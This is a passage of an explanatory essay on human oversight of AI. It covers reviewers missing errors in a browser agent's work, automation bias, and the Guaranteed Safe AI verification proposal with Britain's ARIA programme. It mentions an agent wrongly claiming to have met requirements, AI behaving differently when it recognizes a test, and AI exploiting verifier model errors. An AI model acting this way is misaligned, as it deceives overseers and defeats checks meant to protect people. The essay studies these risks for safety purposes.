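Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and participants did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which emphasizes the process.

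For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface with links to the log. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

When participants recognized a wrong answer, they needed 230 seconds on average with the new interface instead of 271. When they missed one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With only 12 people, the time saving could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. A plausible reason for the rise is that the checklist followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

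### Automation bias and the duty to oversee

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make this problem worse. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. As agents improve, people also get less practice at the task, so they are less able to step in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers use people's approvals to train an agent, careless approvals may teach it to produce work that is easy to approve.

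Their paper is an argument based on earlier research, not a new experiment. Much of that research concerns other kinds of automation, and some of the evidence about agents is self-reported. The authors consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly or how far people's judgement declines.

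The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene and to override, reverse or disregard that output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. The browser study gives this objection some support, because its participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers even though they could read the log, repeat the task themselves and reject the answer.

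Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers catch them. The same tests could show whether their broader argument is right.

### What carries over to formal proof

The people who checked Magentic-UI had to look for mistakes in a long series of steps. In a formal proof, the kernel checks the steps, and people mainly have to check the statement and the definitions it depends on.

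Software can help people pick out the definitions they need to read. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 items in its project. A tool called Lean Compass narrows these down to 14 that a person should read.

False confidence probably does carry over. Lean's acceptance is like a green tick for the proof, but a reader may take it to mean that the theorem is stated correctly too, especially if an AI system has written a fluent explanation of it. The loss of skill could also matter. Taylor had learned enough Lean to check AI-written versions of his theorems, but someone who has only ever approved such code may be unable to check it.

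The suggested remedies are easier to use in formal mathematics than in most other fields. A reviewer can write their own version of a theorem before looking at the AI system's version, and Lean can then check a proof that the two are equivalent. This won't help if both versions use the same faulty definition. An organizer can also easily plant errors by removing a condition from a correct statement or changing < to ≤, and then count how many reviewers notice.

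### How often do people miss a wrong statement?

No known experiment with Lean or any other proof assistant measures whether users notice that a specification does not match the requirements. Beckert and Grebing came close when they gave KeY users a specification that did not capture the requirements they had described. They planned to ask users who found a proof in time whether the specification captured those requirements, but they don't report the answers.

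In the nearest experiment, which is about robots, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. A specification might require a robot to stay away from its opponents throughout a game and reach the flag before the end. Participants saw a game of capture the flag and a specification, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses.

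Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so calling them all valid would have scored about 50%. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Such a specification is too weak, like the theorem statements whose errors a proof can't reveal. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

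Translating the symbols into English words made no significant difference. This is a reason for caution about systems that ask people to approve an English version of a formal rule, although a symbol-by-symbol translation may be harder to follow than a well-written explanation. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident.

The 45% figure is weak evidence of how well mathematicians would do. Only 13 of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods, and the others learned the notation during the experiment. The participants also had to work out everything a specification would allow in a game, whereas a mathematician can compare a Lean statement with a theorem they already know. Training doesn't eliminate mistakes, however. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a formal specification course interpreted the symbols of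 the specification language Z correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incompletely specified operations 63%.

Records of corrected errors can't supply the missing number either. *Formal Conjectures* sorts the wrong statements found in its collection by cause and attributes 103 of them, about 35%, to details of how Lean represents things, such as the fact that its natural numbers include zero. But these are only the errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many reviewers had missed them before or how many errors remain.

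Material now exists for a proper test of how well people spot mismatches between a mathematical claim and its Lean version. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 cases from 18 real Lean projects, each with a claim, its Lean version and the definitions needed to understand it. In 110 cases, the Lean version doesn't match the claim. So far the researchers have used the cases to test language models. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly and 34 cases incorrectly. Some of those 34 may be errors in the answer key, because GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version and a person judged only the cases the model was unsure about. If people checked the whole key, researchers could give the same cases to mathematicians and count how many mismatches they miss.

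## Proofs as a means of overseeing AI: the guaranteed safe AI proposal

Overlooking a wrong formal statement would be more serious if a proof determined what an AI system was allowed to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs this way. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Under the proposal, people inspect a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and a definition of acceptable results, and a program checks the system's behaviour against both, so people don't have to understand how the system works.

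Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. A long record without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. The record also stops being a good predictor if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

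### A verifier for a reservoir

The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of actions, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof or calculates a limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose an AI system decides every hour how much water to release from a reservoir. In the world model, the new level is the old level plus the inflow minus the release, and the inflow is anything from 0 to 3 units. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. When the level is 99, the system proposes to release 1 unit. The verifier rejects this, because an inflow of 3 would raise the level to 101. It accepts a release of 2, since the level then can't exceed

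$$99 + 3 - 2 = 100$$

It must also check that a safe release will be available in the next hour, which is true if the gates can let out 3 units.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only its proposal. But the verifier doesn't check the world model or the specification. If a storm brings 5 units, more than the model allows, the reservoir overflows despite a valid proof. Releasing 50 units at once meets the specification but may flood the town downstream. Someone who knows the river could catch both mistakes without knowing anything about neural networks.

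The model gives a range for the inflow instead of predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior the same way. The model would list the ways a person might behave, and the verifier would have to show that the action is safe in every case.

Many systems run for years and depend on chance, so a verifier can't work through every possible future, but it can check a certificate that gives every state of the system a score. Suppose the score is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Then the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is no higher than the score at the start. If the system starts with a score of 0.000001, the risk under the model is at most one in a million. Finding such a score can be very hard. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, now directs a British research programme based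 on it. In *Safeguarded AI*, she expects AI to search for certificates, because checking one takes much less work than finding one.

### What people would inspect

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, including these four:

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security faults. | the inputs allowed and what an attacker can do |
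| Driving a car | The car follows a rulebook, with a shorter one for its backup system. | the car's parts, other road users and the weather |
| Screening orders for DNA | The system rejects sequences that could help make pathogens or poisons and accepts useful ones. | how molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilizing the climate | The climate stays stable and the ecosystem healthy. | how the climate responds to each intervention |

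The first application is close to what program verifiers already do. The last specification is still only a goal stated in English, and turning it into mathematics would require deciding how much warming counts as stable, for whom and over what period.

The proposal ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Specifications range from none to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues don't think people need to read the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it. Mathematicians can rely on a small kernel for the same reason.

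They also expect political benefits. Regulators and the public could read a specification and object to it, which they can't do with the inside of a neural network. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties. But each country would need to know that a proof is about the system the other is actually running, which Ammann's programme also lists as an unsolved problem.

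### One in a million or one in a hundred

Suppose a proof limits the risk of harm to one in a million, given the world model, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. The proof gives no information about what happens in that case, so a cautious calculation has to assume that harm is certain:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \underbrace{0.99 \times 0.000001}_{\text{model right}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.01 \times 1}_{\text{model wrong}} \;\approx\; 0.010001$$

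The guaranteed limit is just over 1%, about 10,000 times the figure in the proof. A proof that harm is impossible if the model is correct would lower the limit only from 1.0001% to 1%, whereas halving the chance that the model is wrong would nearly halve the limit. A 1% chance that the specification omits a serious harm would raise the limit to about 2%.

The true risk may be far lower, because many errors in a model do no damage. If a wrong model led to harm in one case in a hundred, the total risk would be about 0.01%. But the one-in-a-hundred figure can't be derived from the proof and would have to come from experience or judgement.

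Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A system that makes one decision a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. Even if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 59% for the whole year, compared with 99.86% for a single day. The guaranteed safe AI proposal therefore includes approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes the check again. Repeating the same check every day with the same model would not improve the yearly guarantee, because 365 days at 99.86% also come to 59%. The time limit is useful if somebody compares the model with what happened each day and corrects it.

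The 1% may also be too low. An engineer might estimate it from the model's past accuracy, but an AI system that searches for actions the verifier will accept may settle on ones that pass only because the model is wrong about them. A chatbot that rewrites its answer until Amazon's checker accepts it creates the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem for specifications and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

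### Mars landers, viruses and contradictions

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that it would land safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

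Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a human body would also require detailed data about that particular body. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't even clear which people's minds a simulation should include.

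In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the approach has only "moved" the problem, because developers now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they worked directly on a list of the threats that worry them.

Large models may also contain contradictions, as SUMO still did after more than 20 years. In a safety proof, a contradiction could make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose one engineer writes that a reservoir's inflow is at most 3, and another adds that it is at least 4 during storms. No value satisfies both statements during a storm, so the model contains no case in which the reservoir overflows then. The verifier would therefore approve any release, even releasing no water.

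A large specification would also be very hard to audit. Axiom's thousands of lines of definitions at least describe groups that mathematicians agree on, whereas people disagree about what counts as "harm". In the capture-the-flag experiment, even short specifications misled people.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show that, under their definitions, an artificial general intelligence can't be both safe and trusted. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. This result matters little for the reservoir, because its controller doesn't have to match people at everything and its specification covers only the water level.

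### Narrower claims and wider margins

The proposal's supporters reply that many useful guarantees don't require a model of a human body. A reader who commented on Dickson's essay accused him of attacking a more ambitious plan than the one in the 2024 paper, which mentions DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This guarantee requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine will not make them. But the paper also describes a hypothetical system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that. The narrow version is feasible because it avoids the difficult question of whether a sequence not on the list is dangerous.

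Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, although a list of threats also makes assumptions explicit and may be easier to read. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't audit.

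Another reply is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. If engineers raise the maximum inflow from 3 to 5, a storm of 5 units no longer causes an overflow. But the system must then release 4 units instead of 2 when the level is 99, which leaves less water for a drought. If they raised the maximum to 200, no release the gates could manage would pass the check. Wide margins suit water levels better than a chatbot's effects on its users, because a model that included every possible user reaction would probably include one that made any given answer harmful.

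Run-time monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors. A gauge measures the inflow, and a simple backup system opens the spillway if the inflow exceeds 3 units. Dalrymple and colleagues stress the backup because operators can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car. If monitoring caught nine out of ten model errors in time, the 1% in the calculation would fall to 0.1%. But monitoring only helps if the error shows before the damage is done, and the first sign of a dangerous DNA sequence might be an outbreak.

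AI systems could also help people find mistakes in a specification by looking for cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Suppose the second candidate for the reservoir also limits the release to 10 units an hour. The AI system would then present a release of 50 units an hour for the engineers to accept or reject. They can decide without reading any logic, as with the situations that Amazon's service generates. However, if both candidates leave out the fish in the river, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

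### Britain's £59 million programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through a programme that Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

Under the original plan, researchers would build tools for writing world models and specifications, a separate organization would receive £18 million to develop AI that used those tools, and other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build support for a rule requiring powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

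In April 2025 nine teams received funding to prepare applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA cancelled the AI strand later that year, while choosing who would get the £18 million, and spent the money on the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that he would more likely than not have chosen nobody. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

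ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It said the original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI, but that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

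The results so far are mostly theory and preparation. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. In late November 2026, ARIA still described its demonstrations as upcoming and gave no figures for an AI system operating under a proven limit on risk.

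The cybersecurity work should produce results that are easier to judge. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a funding call in which teams work in eight-week sprints and a central partner tries to break into each verified system.

There is a precedent in a project by the US defence agency DARPA, where verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Proofs suit security well because they cover every possible input. ARIA points out that defenders have to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one.

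But the seL4 result shows that people can prove ordinary software secure, which doesn't mean they can oversee an AI system through proofs. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader welcomed better software security but called it "not really an AI safety agenda". That seems too harsh for software that confines AI agents, since an agent that can't break out can do less harm whatever its goals. It is a fair description, though, of how far the programme has moved from its original aim, because verified software doesn't help people decide whether an agent's advice or its plan for a power grid is safe to follow.

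### What cheap proofs change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees were very hard to obtain, even for simple properties of software, because the work required highly specialized labour. They hoped AI would take over much of it. AI has done so sooner than Dalrymple expected, and a model can now write millions of lines of proof that a kernel accepts.

This weakens one of the main practical objections to the proposal. Engineers can realistically prove a system safe again after every change, or use a more pessimistic model even though it makes the proof harder. They can also demand extra proofs that test the model. For the reservoir, they could ask for a proof that some inflow is possible in every kind of weather, which would expose the contradiction about storms.

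Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people measure how much water a storm brings, or decide how much risk the town downstream should accept so that farmers have water in a drought. In the arithmetic above, it reduces the one in a million but leaves the 1% unchanged. It also doesn't help if a model of a chatbot's users is too vague to imply that an answer is safe, because then there is no valid proof to find.

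They may even make the auditing harder. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more proofs, and ARIA is funding research on how people can review them. AI systems will probably help write the specifications and assumptions too. Ammann assumes they can help without anybody trusting them blindly, but concedes that how much they can contribute depends on how well aligned and reliable they are. Somebody has to compare the model with the river, because a kernel can't check whether a statement about the river is true.
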